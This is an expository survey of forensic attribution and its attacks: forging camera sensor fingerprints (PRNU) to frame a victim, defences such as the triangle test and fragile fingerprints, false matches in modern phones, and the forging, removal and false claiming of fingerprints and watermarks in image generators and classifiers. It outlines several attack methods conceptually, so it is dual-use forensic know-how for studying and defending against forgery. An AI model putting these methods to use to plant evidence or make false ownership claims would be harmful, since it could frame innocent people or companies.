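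Something besides the copied noise probably helps this version hold up better as N grows. Each source photograph's noise is present in both forgeries at 1/N of its strength, so it adds about 1/N² to the correlation. Together, the N photographs add about 1/N, which declines at the same rate as before. But Li and colleagues note that the two forgeries also share noise from the camera Eve took them with, and this noise doesn't shrink as she collects more of Alice's photographs. In the experiment, both pictures came from the same A520, and Eve had only lightly denoised them.

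Eve can remove this second clue by using two cameras. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) makes this criticism of a proposal to identify phones by their camera sensors. Under the proposal, the user takes two pictures at each login, and the system rejects them if they are suspiciously alike. Eve could also estimate Alice's fingerprint from different photographs for each forgery, so that the two estimates would not share the same errors.

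### How well the false-alarm rate is known

A false alarm here means that the test wrongly supports Alice's claim of forgery. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but had only 358 calibration photographs. On average, fewer than one of these would exceed even the lower threshold. They therefore relied on the fitted curve to predict how often innocent images would produce deviations larger than almost any they had seen. Checking a rate of one in 10,000 directly would take tens of thousands of innocent photographs, because 10,000 would produce only one false alarm on average. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, found with simulated sensors and a different triangle statistic that innocent pictures score high often enough to make a fixed cut-off unsafe.

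The individual test's false-alarm rate also applies to each candidate photograph separately. If Alice tests 300 photographs that Eve did not use, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 26%. One photograph above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of forgery, but 20 out of 300 would be very strong evidence.

For the pooled test, Barni and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the false-alarm rate. The 2011 experiment kept the suspect picture fixed and varied the group of candidates, so its rate is how often a randomly chosen group would wrongly indicate that this picture was forged. A judge would more likely want to know how often the test would flag a genuine photograph from Alice's camera as forged. To measure this, researchers have to keep the candidates fixed and test many genuine pictures.

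Genuine pictures of the same scene carry a higher risk than others. If Alice photographed the same building twice, a few seconds apart, the filter would leave similar traces of windows and brickwork in both residuals, so the residuals would share more than PRNU even though nobody had forged anything. Alice should leave out candidates that show the same scene as the suspect picture, or at least not rely on them.

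### What Alice needs for her defence

Alice needs at least some of the photographs Eve used, unless she has a second forgery. It is reasonable to assume she has them if Eve downloaded them from her public pages, but not if Eve borrowed the camera, took pictures and deleted them before returning it. Quiring and colleagues add that Alice may have to search every photograph she has made public, and can do so only after the forgery exists. They consider the test far too slow for a system that has to check a picture at every login.

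If Alice finds no excess correlation, the picture may be genuine, or she may not have the photographs the test requires. The test can help clear her, but prosecutors cannot treat a negative result as proof that she took the picture.

The court also needs to know where the candidate photographs came from. If Alice did take the picture and wants to disown it, she could add a little of its noise to some of her old photographs and present them as the ones Eve used. Copies that somebody else archived before the dispute would be much harder to fake.

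Alice also needs clean reference images. The 2010 paper assumes she still has her camera and can take new pictures to estimate its fingerprint. For calibration, she needs more photographs that Eve could not have obtained. The experiment used 358 of these, though Fridrich says far fewer may be enough in some cases. Someone who has lost the camera and posted every picture they took with it may have no photographs they can be sure Eve did not use.

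Finally, the test relies on Eve having estimated the fingerprint by averaging. Goljan and colleagues argued that any way of estimating it from photographs is essentially some form of averaging, so part of each photograph's noise will always remain in the estimate. But Eve can still choose how to average. She can limit unusually large values in each residual, which removes some of the most recognisable traces, or she can estimate each small block of the fingerprint from a different random selection of photographs, as Li and colleagues later did, so that no photograph leaves its noise across the whole forgery.

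## 2011–2026: better camera forgeries and the state of the evidence

The triangle test works because every photograph Eve uses to estimate the fingerprint leaves some of its own noise in the estimate. In *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2022) showed that such estimates reveal a considerable amount about the photographs used to make them, and treated this as a threat to privacy. Alice can use the same leakage as evidence of forgery, so researchers who worked on Eve's attack after 2011 looked for ways to reduce it.

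### Spreading the copied noise

Caldelli, Amerini and Novi (2011), in *An analysis on attacker actions in fingerprint-copy attack in source camera identification*, asked whether a more sophisticated forger could defeat the triangle test and demonstrated ways to improve her forgeries. De Rosa and colleagues (2014) cited this work as showing that such a forger could invalidate the test. Marra, Roli and colleagues (2014), in *Attacking the triangle test in sensor-based camera identification*, described the contest as a two-party game and reported that their new forging algorithm significantly improved the forger's success rate in typical scenarios.

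In the 2017 attack by Li and colleagues, Eve estimates the fingerprint block by block. She divides her picture and all N of Alice's photographs into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. For each block, she picks 10 of Alice's photographs at random, estimates that part of the fingerprint from them, and plants it in her picture. To set the strength α, she chooses the value that changes each block by a fixed amount, which doesn't require knowing Alice's true fingerprint. At one setting, a typical pixel changes by about 0.8 brightness levels out of 255.

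The experiments used 2,900 photographs from four cameras. Alice had a Nikon D7000, and Eve had another D7000, a Canon EOS 400D and a Pentax K20D. The table shows how many of the source photographs the triangle test identified when Eve used the second Nikon, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

| Photographs Eve had | Identified after standard copying | Identified after block-by-block copying |
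|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% |
| 50 | 98% | 85% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% |
| 200 | 80% | 18% |
| 300 | 67% | 7% |

At least 99.7% of the block-by-block forgeries in the table still matched Alice's camera. Standard copying was much easier to detect here than in the 2011 experiment, where the test found only 3–15% of the sources at N = 200. The strength of the planted pattern probably explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues reduced the pattern's typical change to about 0.45 brightness levels, the detection rate for standard copying at N = 200 fell from 80% to 42%.

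Strength also seems to explain much of the gain from working in blocks. With N = 100, each photograph contributes to about a tenth of the blocks, but its noise is ten times as strong there as in an average of all 100, so its total contribution is the same for a given α. An estimate from 10 photographs is noisier than one from 100, so a change of fixed size contains more noise and less of the camera's pattern. If the noise in each residual has 50 times the energy of the pattern, α has to fall by half to keep the change the same size, and the excess correlation that the triangle test measures falls with it.

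The results for larger blocks fit this account. Each picture has only four blocks of 512 × 512 pixels, and about 66% of the photographs (0.9⁴) contribute to none of them. The test identified 31% of the photographs, close to the 34% that Eve should have used. Some of these had higher correlations with the forgery than standard copying produces, which would make them conspicuous. Li and colleagues chose the smaller blocks to avoid this.

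Weaker planting makes forgeries less likely to match Alice's camera. At the 0.45 setting and N = 100, the triangle test found only 12% of the sources, but the share of forgeries that matched fell to 94% with the second Nikon and about 80% with the other two cameras.

The random choices also help Eve when Alice compares two forgeries, because the forgeries no longer contain the same estimation errors. At the stronger setting and N = 100, this comparison detected all the pairs from the second Nikon after standard copying and 63% after block-by-block copying. For the Pentax, it detected 85% after block-by-block copying. Li and colleagues suggest that two cameras of the same model process pictures in similar ways, which makes Eve's forgeries less distinctive.

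### A better pooled test

Block-by-block copying weakened the pooled triangle test, which examines many candidate photographs together, less than it weakened the individual test. It lowered the pooled test's average detection rate by 10 percentage points at N = 100 and 30 points at N = 300, compared with 38 and 60 points for the individual test in the table. Barni and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the pooled test greatly reduces the effect of the counter-attacks published up to then.

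They also improved it by restoring the sign that each deviation loses when the original version squares it:

V = Σ sign(dᵢ) × (dᵢ/σ)²,

where dᵢ is candidate i's deviation from the predicted correlation and σ is the standard deviation of these deviations for innocent photographs. Random deviations now tend to cancel out, while the small positive ones that copying causes add up. Suppose 1,000 source photographs each deviate upwards by an average of 0.12σ, far too little to detect individually. On a bell-curve model, V rises by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations, and the unsigned sum by only about 0.3.

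The measured difference was similar. In the hardest case, where Eve had estimated the fingerprint from 1,000 photographs and the pictures were only 1024 × 1024 pixels, the signed test detected 95% of the forgeries and the original test detected 7.7%. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 3%, which is high for evidence in court. Alice had all 1,000 photographs and Eve used standard copying, so the experiment does not show how well the signed test works against forgeries made in blocks.

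### Fragile fingerprints

Quiring and Kirchner proposed another defence, which tries to hide part of the fingerprint from Eve. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones, so many of those disappear. PRNU is spread almost evenly over all 64 patterns, so compression removes much of its fine detail. If Alice publishes only JPEGs and keeps some uncompressed pictures private, she has a part of the fingerprint, called the fragile fingerprint, that Eve cannot easily estimate.

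An examiner with an uncompressed picture can ignore the coarser patterns and look for Alice's fingerprint in the finest ones. In the 2019 security analysis by Quiring and colleagues, the 28 finest patterns identified cameras in one large image collection as well as all 64 did, and identification remained almost perfect with 15.

The safety of the fragile fingerprint depends on the quality of the published JPEGs. Eve could copy it at quality 100. When the photographs were saved at quality 85 and the examiner used only the 15 finest patterns, she failed at every planting strength, even with 4,648 photographs. The 1.4 million images that the researchers collected from Twitter, Flickr and three other sites had an average quality of 83.5. The standard deviation was 9.2, so a fair number of people probably post images at qualities above 90, where the defence becomes doubtful.

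Eve might try to reconstruct the detail that compression removed. The researchers tried this with an optimisation method that predicts whether each missing value was negative, close to zero or positive. At quality 100, it was right about 40% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Using the reconstructed pictures made Eve's estimate worse. A statistical test found some remaining dependence between Alice's fragile fingerprint and Eve's full estimate, but nobody has shown how to exploit it.

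Alice should also estimate her fingerprint from pictures that she has never published in any form. If Eve has JPEG copies of those pictures, the strong guarantees apply only at quality 70 or below.

The fragile fingerprint and the triangle test work well together. At quality 90, Eve can get past a check of the 28 finest patterns if she plants her estimate very strongly, but at that strength the triangle test identifies more than half of her source photographs. The fragile fingerprint is useful only if the suspect picture is uncompressed. If Eve saves her forgery as an ordinary JPEG, the missing fine detail is not evidence of forgery, because Alice's genuine JPEGs lack it too.

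### The phone that was supposed to be a password

In 2018, Ba, Piao and colleagues proposed in *ABC* that banks and other services could recognise a customer's phone by its PRNU. A phone's small sensor has a much stronger pattern than a conventional camera's, and they found that one photograph was enough to register the phone. To log in, the user photographs two QR codes on a screen and sends the pictures to a server.

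The server first checks that both pictures carry the registered phone's fingerprint. It then compares the two pictures, because forgeries from the same attacker would share the attacker's own camera fingerprint as well as the victim's. An attacker could avoid this by removing their own fingerprint, so the server also hides a faint noise pattern in the QR codes, which the expected removal method would remove too. In experiments with 16,000 images from 40 phones, Ba and colleagues reported error rates below 0.5%, including for 4,000 forged images.

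The two-camera attack that Quiring and colleagues described defeats the comparison. An attacker can also get around the hidden pattern by estimating their own camera's fingerprint beforehand, from as few as five unrelated photographs, and subtracting that estimate from the pictures of the QR codes. The estimate does not contain the hidden pattern, so subtracting it leaves the pattern in place. This raised the acceptance rate for forgeries from 0.5% to 54.1%.

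Benegui and Ionescu (2021) tried to repair the system by adding signals from the phone's motion sensors, which people don't usually post online. In *Camera Fingerprinting Authentication Revisited*, Maier, Erb and colleagues (2020) reproduced several PRNU login schemes with 56,630 images from 3,809 devices. They found problems that earlier work had not discussed, and they implemented their own attacks. PRNU makes a poor password because people reveal it in every photograph they publish and cannot change it without changing phones.

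### Forgeries by neural networks

*SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2019) trained neural networks to make AI-generated images look as if they were taken by a particular camera model. The method adds the processing traces that all cameras of that model share. These traces might suggest that a picture came from an iPhone 4s, but they cannot show which one. SpoC therefore does not forge the PRNU of Alice's camera, and a picture altered this way should not pass a PRNU test for that camera.

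SpoC uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images and another learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. A third network had already been trained to recognise camera models, using 20,394 photographs from 600 models. It measures how closely an altered image resembles the target model's photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues used 400 photographs from each target model and needed no access to the classifiers they wanted to fool.

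Four classifiers attributed 56–73% of the altered images to the intended model, compared with 10% by chance. SpoC also made the images harder to recognise as AI-generated, reducing the detection rates of five detectors from 76–99.9% to 4–46%. The alterations were fairly large, about seven brightness levels for a typical pixel. Elliethy (2023) continued this work in *Neural noiseprint transfer* by transferring noiseprints, which are camera-model traces that a neural network extracts.

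Geradts cites a 2025 paper, *Spoofing camera source attribution via PRNU transfer attacks on physical and AI-generated images*, that comes closer to framing an individual. An AI-generated picture suits Eve because it has no sensor pattern to remove, but it may have other recognisable noise. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) estimated fingerprints for ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 from three images each. Other images from the same generator matched very strongly if they had the same resolution. Alice might therefore be able to link two forgeries that Eve made with one generator by the noise they share.

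Learned forgery could weaken the triangle test, which relies on the noise that averaging carries over from each photograph. A network that has learned from many photographs need not add up their residuals. It may reproduce what the photographs have in common while keeping little of the noise specific to each one. It might also memorise some of that noise, which could leave traces in the forgery. Geradts considers it an open problem to detect such forgeries with a method that an examiner can explain in court.

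### False matches without a forger

The error rates that made PRNU convincing came from cameras sold before 2010. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, measured them again on over 33,000 Flickr photographs from 45 recent phone models and 25 recent camera models. They compared each user's fingerprint with other people's pictures from the same model, and counted how often the PCE was above the usual threshold of 60.

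| Device | False matches |
|---|---|
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% |
| Apple iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Other iPhones tested | 0–0.8% |

The 2009 test had a false-alarm rate of 0.0024%. The likelihood ratio of a match cannot exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate, even if the test never misses a true match. The ratio is therefore at most 5.5 for telling one Galaxy S10 from another, and at most 1.01 for the X-T30, where a match is practically worthless. Iuliani and colleagues could confirm that the X-T30 pictures came from different cameras because Fujifilm records serial numbers in its image files.

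A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often had higher PCE values than the median true match. The likely cause is software in recent devices, which merges pixels, combines exposures and enhances pictures in ways that can leave the same pattern in every device of a model. Most of the iPhone 11 Pro false matches involved portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro had 27.4% false matches at 20 megapixels and none at its full 40, which suggests that merging neighbouring pixels was the cause, but another Huawei phone that merges pixels had almost no false matches. The researchers found no explanation for many devices' false matches.

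Albisani, Iuliani and Piva (2021) found the same problem among phones of the same model or brand, especially in pictures with blurred backgrounds, according to Klier and Baier. In 2026 Klier and Baier compared AI-generated images with the fingerprints of 22 phones. Every ChatGPT 5 image matched every phone, and the false-alarm rate for Firefly was 61%. An anomaly in the corner of the images caused the false matches, and cropping all the pictures to the central 512 × 512 pixels eliminated them. The test used only 150 images, so other generators or newer versions may behave differently.

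The triangle test does little to protect Alice here, because nobody copied anything from her photographs. She would need to show that other phones of the same model also match the picture. To avoid the mistake, an examiner has to run that comparison first, with pictures taken in the same mode and resolution.

### The Netherlands Forensic Institute's simulation

In November 2026, Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute released an open-source toolkit for testing how easily someone could fool a PRNU examination. It includes the standard copying attack and a version of the triangle test. Geradts ran both in 100 trials with simulated sensors, so the true source of every picture was known.

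In each trial, Eve estimated the fingerprint of camera A from 10 pictures and planted it in a picture from camera B, with just enough strength to reach a PCE of 60. All the forgeries reached the target without visible changes. An examiner who relied on the PCE alone would have attributed them all to camera A.

The version of the triangle test in the toolkit takes pairs of candidate photographs, i and j, and calculates

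T = max [corr(W_Y, W_i) × corr(W_Y, W_j) × corr(W_i, W_j)],

where W_Y is the noise residual of the suspect picture and the maximum is over all the pairs. It then compares T with the scores of 20 pictures from unrelated cameras. The result, z, says how far T lies above their median, in units of their typical spread.

The area under the curve was 0.999, so a randomly chosen forgery would score higher than a randomly chosen innocent picture 99.9% of the time. At a threshold of about 6.9, the test caught every forgery and flagged 5% of the innocent pictures. At about 10.2, it caught 99% of the forgeries and flagged 1% of the innocent pictures.

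The same data show the risk of using a conventional cut-off instead, such as z = 3. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one innocent picture in 740 would score above that. In the simulation, 13% did, and the highest scored 16.1. Geradts therefore recommends that examiners set the cut-off from a comparison group of real pictures.

Geradts stresses that these thresholds should not be used in casework. Real residuals contain traces of compression and colour processing, and real scenes vary much more than simulated ones. The simulated pictures had only 128 × 128 pixels, and the simulated sensors' sensitivity varied by 3%, about six times as much as in the Canon G2 that Fridrich measured. Eve had just 10 source pictures, and the triangle test is strongest at that number. With 100 innocent pictures, the 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single picture.

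A more basic problem is that the innocent pictures in the simulation came from camera B, so they did not carry Alice's fingerprint and the ordinary PRNU test would already have cleared her. In a real dispute, the examiner has a picture that matches Alice's fingerprint and must decide whether it is forged or genuine. A genuine picture from camera A shares PRNU with all the candidates and would probably also have a high T, because the formula, unlike the 2011 triangle test, does not subtract the correlation that PRNU alone explains. The figure of 0.999 therefore does not measure how well the toolkit separates forgeries from Alice's own photographs.

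### PRNU in court

Courts have heard PRNU evidence since at least 2011. Iuliani and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, a case from that year in the federal court for the Southern District of Alabama. Police forces and intelligence services can run PRNU comparisons with software such as Amped Authenticate and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's PRNU Compare Professional. Investigators often use PRNU in child sexual exploitation cases, where linking a picture to a suspect's phone can be decisive.

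Klier and Baier write in *Source Camera Identification* that the 2009 Flickr test was meant to make PRNU results admissible. Its error rates then established the method as the field's "gold standard". Klier and Baier reviewed 100 publications and found ten on PRNU that reported the error rates needed for checking a particular camera, but all ten used obsolete image collections. A court that hears the 2009 figures in a case about a recent phone may therefore be badly misled about how strong the match is.

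Geradts describes the attack but gives no real case of a planted PRNU fingerprint. Klier and Baier mention framing only as a hypothetical, in which someone generates illegal images with AI and the victim's phone matches them by accident. Accidental matches have been demonstrated on ordinary devices, while planted fingerprints are so far known only from experiments. The absence of known cases is limited reassurance, because an examiner who looks only at the PCE would accept a competent forgery and the case would never come to light.

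Geradts also warns examiners not to stop at a positive triangle test. The test can show that a picture's fingerprint is statistically tied to a certain set of photographs, but not who made the connection or why. Examiners still have to consider where the files came from and how they were processed.

### What each side needed

In nearly every round, the forger could work from photographs the victim had published. To succeed, the defender needed either material the forger did not have or the same photographs as the forger.

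| Round | What the forger needed | What the defender needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle test, 2010–2011 | Several hundred of Alice's photographs, or a weakly planted fingerprint | The photographs Eve used, and others she had never seen |
| Block-by-block copying, 2017 | At least 100 photographs and knowledge of how the triangle test works | Enough of the source photographs for a pooled test |
| Signed pooled test, 2018 | Photographs that Alice could not find or no longer had | Nearly all the photographs available to Eve |
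| Fragile fingerprints, 2019 | Uncompressed or very lightly compressed photographs | Private uncompressed pictures, and an uncompressed suspect picture |
| Phone login, 2018–2021 | The victim's posted photographs, and a second camera or a few extra pictures from the first | A signal that the phone's owner does not publish |
| SpoC, 2019–2021 | A few hundred photographs from any cameras of the target model | A test for the individual sensor, on a device where such tests still work |

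## 2017–2025: neural networks are marked, and the marks are forged

PRNU comes from a camera's sensor, so AI-generated pictures do not have it. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2018) applied the camera method to these pictures and found that image generators leave recognisable patterns of their own. Other researchers had begun deliberately marking neural networks in 2017 so that owners could prove theft. Attackers have since learned to remove both kinds of mark and, with more difficulty, to copy them. They can also claim to own somebody else's model without copying anything from it.

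### Fingerprints of image generators

Marra and colleagues treated each GAN as if it were a camera and averaged the noise residuals R of N of its images:

F̂ = (1/N) ΣR.

This formula assumes that the generator adds the same pattern to every picture, so unlike the camera formula, it gives no extra weight to bright pixels. With two images, the average was mostly leftover picture content, but with 512 it was a regular, repeating pattern. *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints* (Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues, 2022) traces such patterns to the steps in which a GAN enlarges a small image.

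To find a picture's source, Marra and colleagues correlated its residual with each candidate fingerprint. Their largest test covered 20 GAN variants and two Nikon cameras, with 512 images for each fingerprint and another 488 for testing. They attributed 90.3% of the images correctly, against about 5% by chance. The main exceptions were two variants of StarGAN, which uses one set of weights for all its variants. Light JPEG compression of the generated images lowered accuracy only to 90.1%. GANs of the same design had slightly correlated fingerprints, much like cameras of the same model.

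*Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) argues that even two training runs of the same GAN should produce different fingerprints, because each run starts from different random values and ends with different weights. If so, the fingerprint identifies a particular set of weights, as a provenance test must. Marra and colleagues did not determine how fine-tuning affects the fingerprint.

The averaging method does less well on newer generators. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) applied it to GANs and to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture. All the GANs had strong periodic patterns. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tried the method on 12 newer generators, three of them diffusion models, and its accuracy was 66.7%. Klier and Baier found that the noise in AI-generated images is not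 mainly additive, which contradicts the assumption behind the simple average.

A generator's fingerprint is easier to estimate than a camera's, because anyone with access to the generator can make as many pictures as they like, whereas Eve could collect only the photographs Alice had posted. If the pattern has 2% of the energy of the noise, as in the earlier camera example, 10,000 images give an estimate whose correlation with the true pattern is 0.9975. The triangle test would then have to detect an excess correlation of only 0.5%. It would also need the images the forger averaged, which the generator's owner has only if the forger made them on the owner's service and the owner kept copies.

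### Attacks on generator fingerprints

Wesselkamp and colleagues averaged the frequency content of a GAN's images, subtracted the average for real photographs, and treated the difference as the GAN's fingerprint. An attacker can subtract this fingerprint from a new image, remove only the fingerprint's strongest peaks, or delete the image's finest detail. The researchers tried these attacks on 1,000 images from each of eight GANs and limited the change to about eight brightness levels out of 255 for a typical pixel. The table shows how many altered images each detector accepted as real photographs, with the range across the eight GANs.

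| Attack | Detector that uses an averaged fingerprint | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the averaged fingerprint | 74–100% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Remove its strongest peaks | 5–72% | 0–100% | 1–100% |
| Delete the finest detail | 13–85% | 90–100% | 21–100% |

Subtracting the average worked well against the detector that also used an average, but hardly at all against the other two, which had learned to use other traces. Wesselkamp and colleagues concluded that a GAN has no universal fingerprint that an attacker can remove to fool every detector. Likewise, a forger who plants an averaged fingerprint may fail a test based on other traces. The averaging detector was also weak without any attack. Its accuracy was below 62% for five of the eight GANs, where guessing would give 50%, so it would have missed many of their images.

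Yao and Juarez tested 14 fingerprinting methods against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker with full access to the detector can calculate which small pixel changes will alter its output. An attacker without access can collect images from all the candidate generators, train an imitation detector, and hope that changes that fool it also fool the real one. The least informed attacker makes ordinary edits, such as light blurring, compression or resizing. The results for three of the methods show how much the methods differ.

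| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Removal with full access | Removal using an imitation detector | Removal by ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise residuals, as in Marra's work | 67% | 100% | 10% | 2–14% |
| Neural network trained to recognise generators | 98% | 100% | 78% | 1–49% |
| Three numbers describing the image's frequency content | 79% | 99% | 100% | 40–99% |

Noise residuals are the least accurate of the three but by far the hardest to remove without access to the detector. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust in every setting. In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, Yao called the effect of everyday edits "a real wake-up call".

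The figures for imitation detectors are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Yao and Juarez tried six step sizes on each image and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. An attacker who cannot query the real detector would not know which of the six versions to use.

Forgery was harder than removal. Any wrong attribution counts as a removal, but a forger needs the image to be attributed to one particular generator out of the 11 wrong ones. If an attack caused every image to be attributed to a wrong generator at random, only about 9% would be attributed to the intended target. The forger also needs sample images from the target, so ordinary edits don't work. Success varied considerably between targets, so a test can protect one company from being framed and leave another exposed.

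### Copying an image watermark

Companies can also add a watermark to every image their model generates. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between robustness and security. A robust watermark survives compression, cropping and attempts to remove it. A secure one also resists forgery, because only someone with the secret key can produce it. Without security, robustness can help a forger, because the copied mark survives editing as well as the original.

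Some watermarks for diffusion models are hidden structures in the random noise from which a picture is generated. The provider creates the structure with a secret key. To check a picture, the provider runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the structure.

A forger with a similar model can also run the process backwards to estimate the noise. That noise contains the watermark, so the forger can reuse it for another picture without learning the key. One watermarked picture can be enough, because the provider must be able to recognise the watermark in a single picture and so has to put a strong copy in every one. PRNU, by contrast, is so faint that Eve has to average dozens of photographs. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a black-box attack that forges and removes watermarks.

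A cryptographic signature inside the watermark does not prevent forgery by itself, because the forger copies the signature with the watermark. The signed message would have to depend on the picture's content, so that it becomes invalid in a different picture. But if it depends on every detail, cropping or compression will also invalidate it.

Forgers have more to gain as governments adopt watermarks. China requires them for AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act includes machine-readable marks among its transparency requirements, according to Cao and colleagues. A forger could copy a mark to frame a company or to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

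*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* compares images from which an attacker has removed a watermark with ordinary clean images, to see whether the differences reveal the removal method. It notes that Evennou and Kijak independently found that removal can leave a recognisable trace. As with the triangle test, an examiner looks for signs of the attack, but these would not show whose watermark the image once had.

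### Watermarks in classifiers and the ambiguity attack

Much of the early work on marking models concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into dog breeds. In 2017, Yusuke Uchida and colleagues proposed hiding a message in the weights of one layer. In a simple version, the owner has a secret matrix X and reads bit j of the message from the sign of

Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ,

where the sum runs over the layer's weights w. During training, the owner adds a penalty that shrinks as the weights come to give the right message. Liu and colleagues point out that a thief can remove such marks by retraining the model, and that a verifier needs white-box access to read them.

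Yossi Adi and colleagues put the watermark in the model's behaviour instead. The owner builds a trigger set of unusual images, each with a random wrong label, and fine-tunes the model to answer with those labels. An independent model is unlikely to make the same mistakes, and the verifier can check for them with black-box access. When Liu and colleagues tested this with ten categories, independent models gave at most 10% of the planted answers, which is about what guessing would produce.

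Both kinds of watermark are open to an ambiguity attack, in which an attacker finds a second, equally convincing mark in a finished model. For the weight watermark, this takes almost no work if the verifier lets claimants choose their own matrix. An attacker who has the weights picks any message and a random matrix. About half of the bits will come out wrong, and the attacker corrects each one by reversing the signs in the matching row of the matrix. The new matrix gives the attacker's message perfectly, although the weights have not changed. For a trigger set, the attacker searches for altered images that the model happens to get wrong and claims to have planted those mistakes.

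Lixin Fan, Kam Woh Ng and Chee Seng Chan tried to prevent such attacks in 2019 with a secret "passport". The network calculates some of its scaling factors from the passport, so it should work properly only with the right one. Liu and colleagues recount that in 2023 Yiming Chen and colleagues showed an attacker could substitute another passport and keep the accuracy high. This is possible because a model can perform equally well with different scaling factors.

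A simpler defence is for the owner to file a timestamped commitment before releasing the model. The attacker cannot find the second mark until the model exists, so the owner will have the earlier claim. Liu and colleagues knew of no model whose owner had done this.

### Claims prepared before the victim's model exists

Liu and colleagues found a way around the timestamp using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one made for a particular model also fools others trained separately on similar data.

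The accuser trains a model and several others for practice, then adjusts 100 images until these models tend to make the intended mistakes. The accuser files the images and the wrong answers with a timestamp, just as an honest owner would. Later, a competitor independently trains a model for the same task. If that model makes enough of the same mistakes, the accuser presents the older filing as proof of theft. The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's, but doesn't need to know anything about the competitor's model, or even that it will exist.

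The researchers attacked six schemes. Adi's scheme, EWE and the blind watermark all plant wrong labels. EWE ties them closely to the model's normal task, and the blind watermark makes the trigger images look ordinary. DAWN gives wrong answers to a few customer queries, so that a copy trained on the answers learns the mistakes. Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint uses adversarial examples that are supposed to transfer only to copies. Dataset inference tests whether the suspect model treats the owner's training data differently from other data.

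The verifier also has to decide how high a score proves theft. Liu and colleagues' strictest threshold was the lowest score among known copies. Their mixed threshold, which they thought most sensible in practice, was the average for copies and independent models. The table shows both thresholds and the score of a false claim against an innocent model. The models sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the two sides' models had different training data and architectures.

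| Scheme | Mixed threshold | Strictest threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Lukas | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

For the first five schemes, the score is the percentage of matching answers. Three of them have the same score because the same adversarial images work against all three. Dataset inference is scored by effect size. Its thresholds are in an odd order because innocent models scored higher than copies, and it was giving false alarms even before anyone attacked it.

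At the mixed threshold, false claims succeeded against every scheme in every test. At the strictest threshold, they failed against both the blind watermark and DAWN in this test, and against the blind watermark in a similar test with larger photographs. But the strictest threshold for the blind watermark was 100%, so a thief could escape by changing one answer out of 100.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises features of faces. They knew nothing about its architecture or training data, yet its outputs matched about 68% of the answers in their trigger sets. That was above the strictest threshold for all five of the schemes that count answers, so it was enough to win the dispute. A 68% match is much less remarkable here than it would be with ten categories, because this task had only two possible labels.

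The attack takes little compute. In the ten-category test, making the trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training ten practice models took another three hours. The accuser's own model can also be fairly poor. One with 75% accuracy was enough to claim a model with 86.3% accuracy at the mixed thresholds.

### Remedies for false claims

A verifier can train several independent models and run the accuser's evidence on them. If the evidence makes all of them look stolen, the verifier should reject it. An accuser might use repeated disputes to learn how the verifier's models behave and then make evidence that doesn't match them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive.

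The verifier could also choose the trigger set. This can wait until there is a dispute if the mark is a fingerprint, but a watermark requires the verifier to take part before every release, because the owner must train the planted answers into the model. Letting the verifier choose would not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

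Cryptographic proofs that the accuser followed the correct procedure are less promising. For a watermark, the accuser can choose adversarial images before the steps the proof covers. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover all of the accuser's model training, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

Developers can partly protect their own models through adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer adversarial examples correctly. In the ten-category task, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi's scheme. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and training took 3 to 30 times as long. Innocent developers also have to pay for the extra training before anyone has accused them.

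### FIT-Print

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first showed that false claims also threaten fingerprints that compare the outputs of two models directly. To make a false claim, the accuser needs questions on which unrelated models agree. Shao and colleagues created such questions by altering images to make them unusually easy, so that all the models would answer correctly with high confidence.

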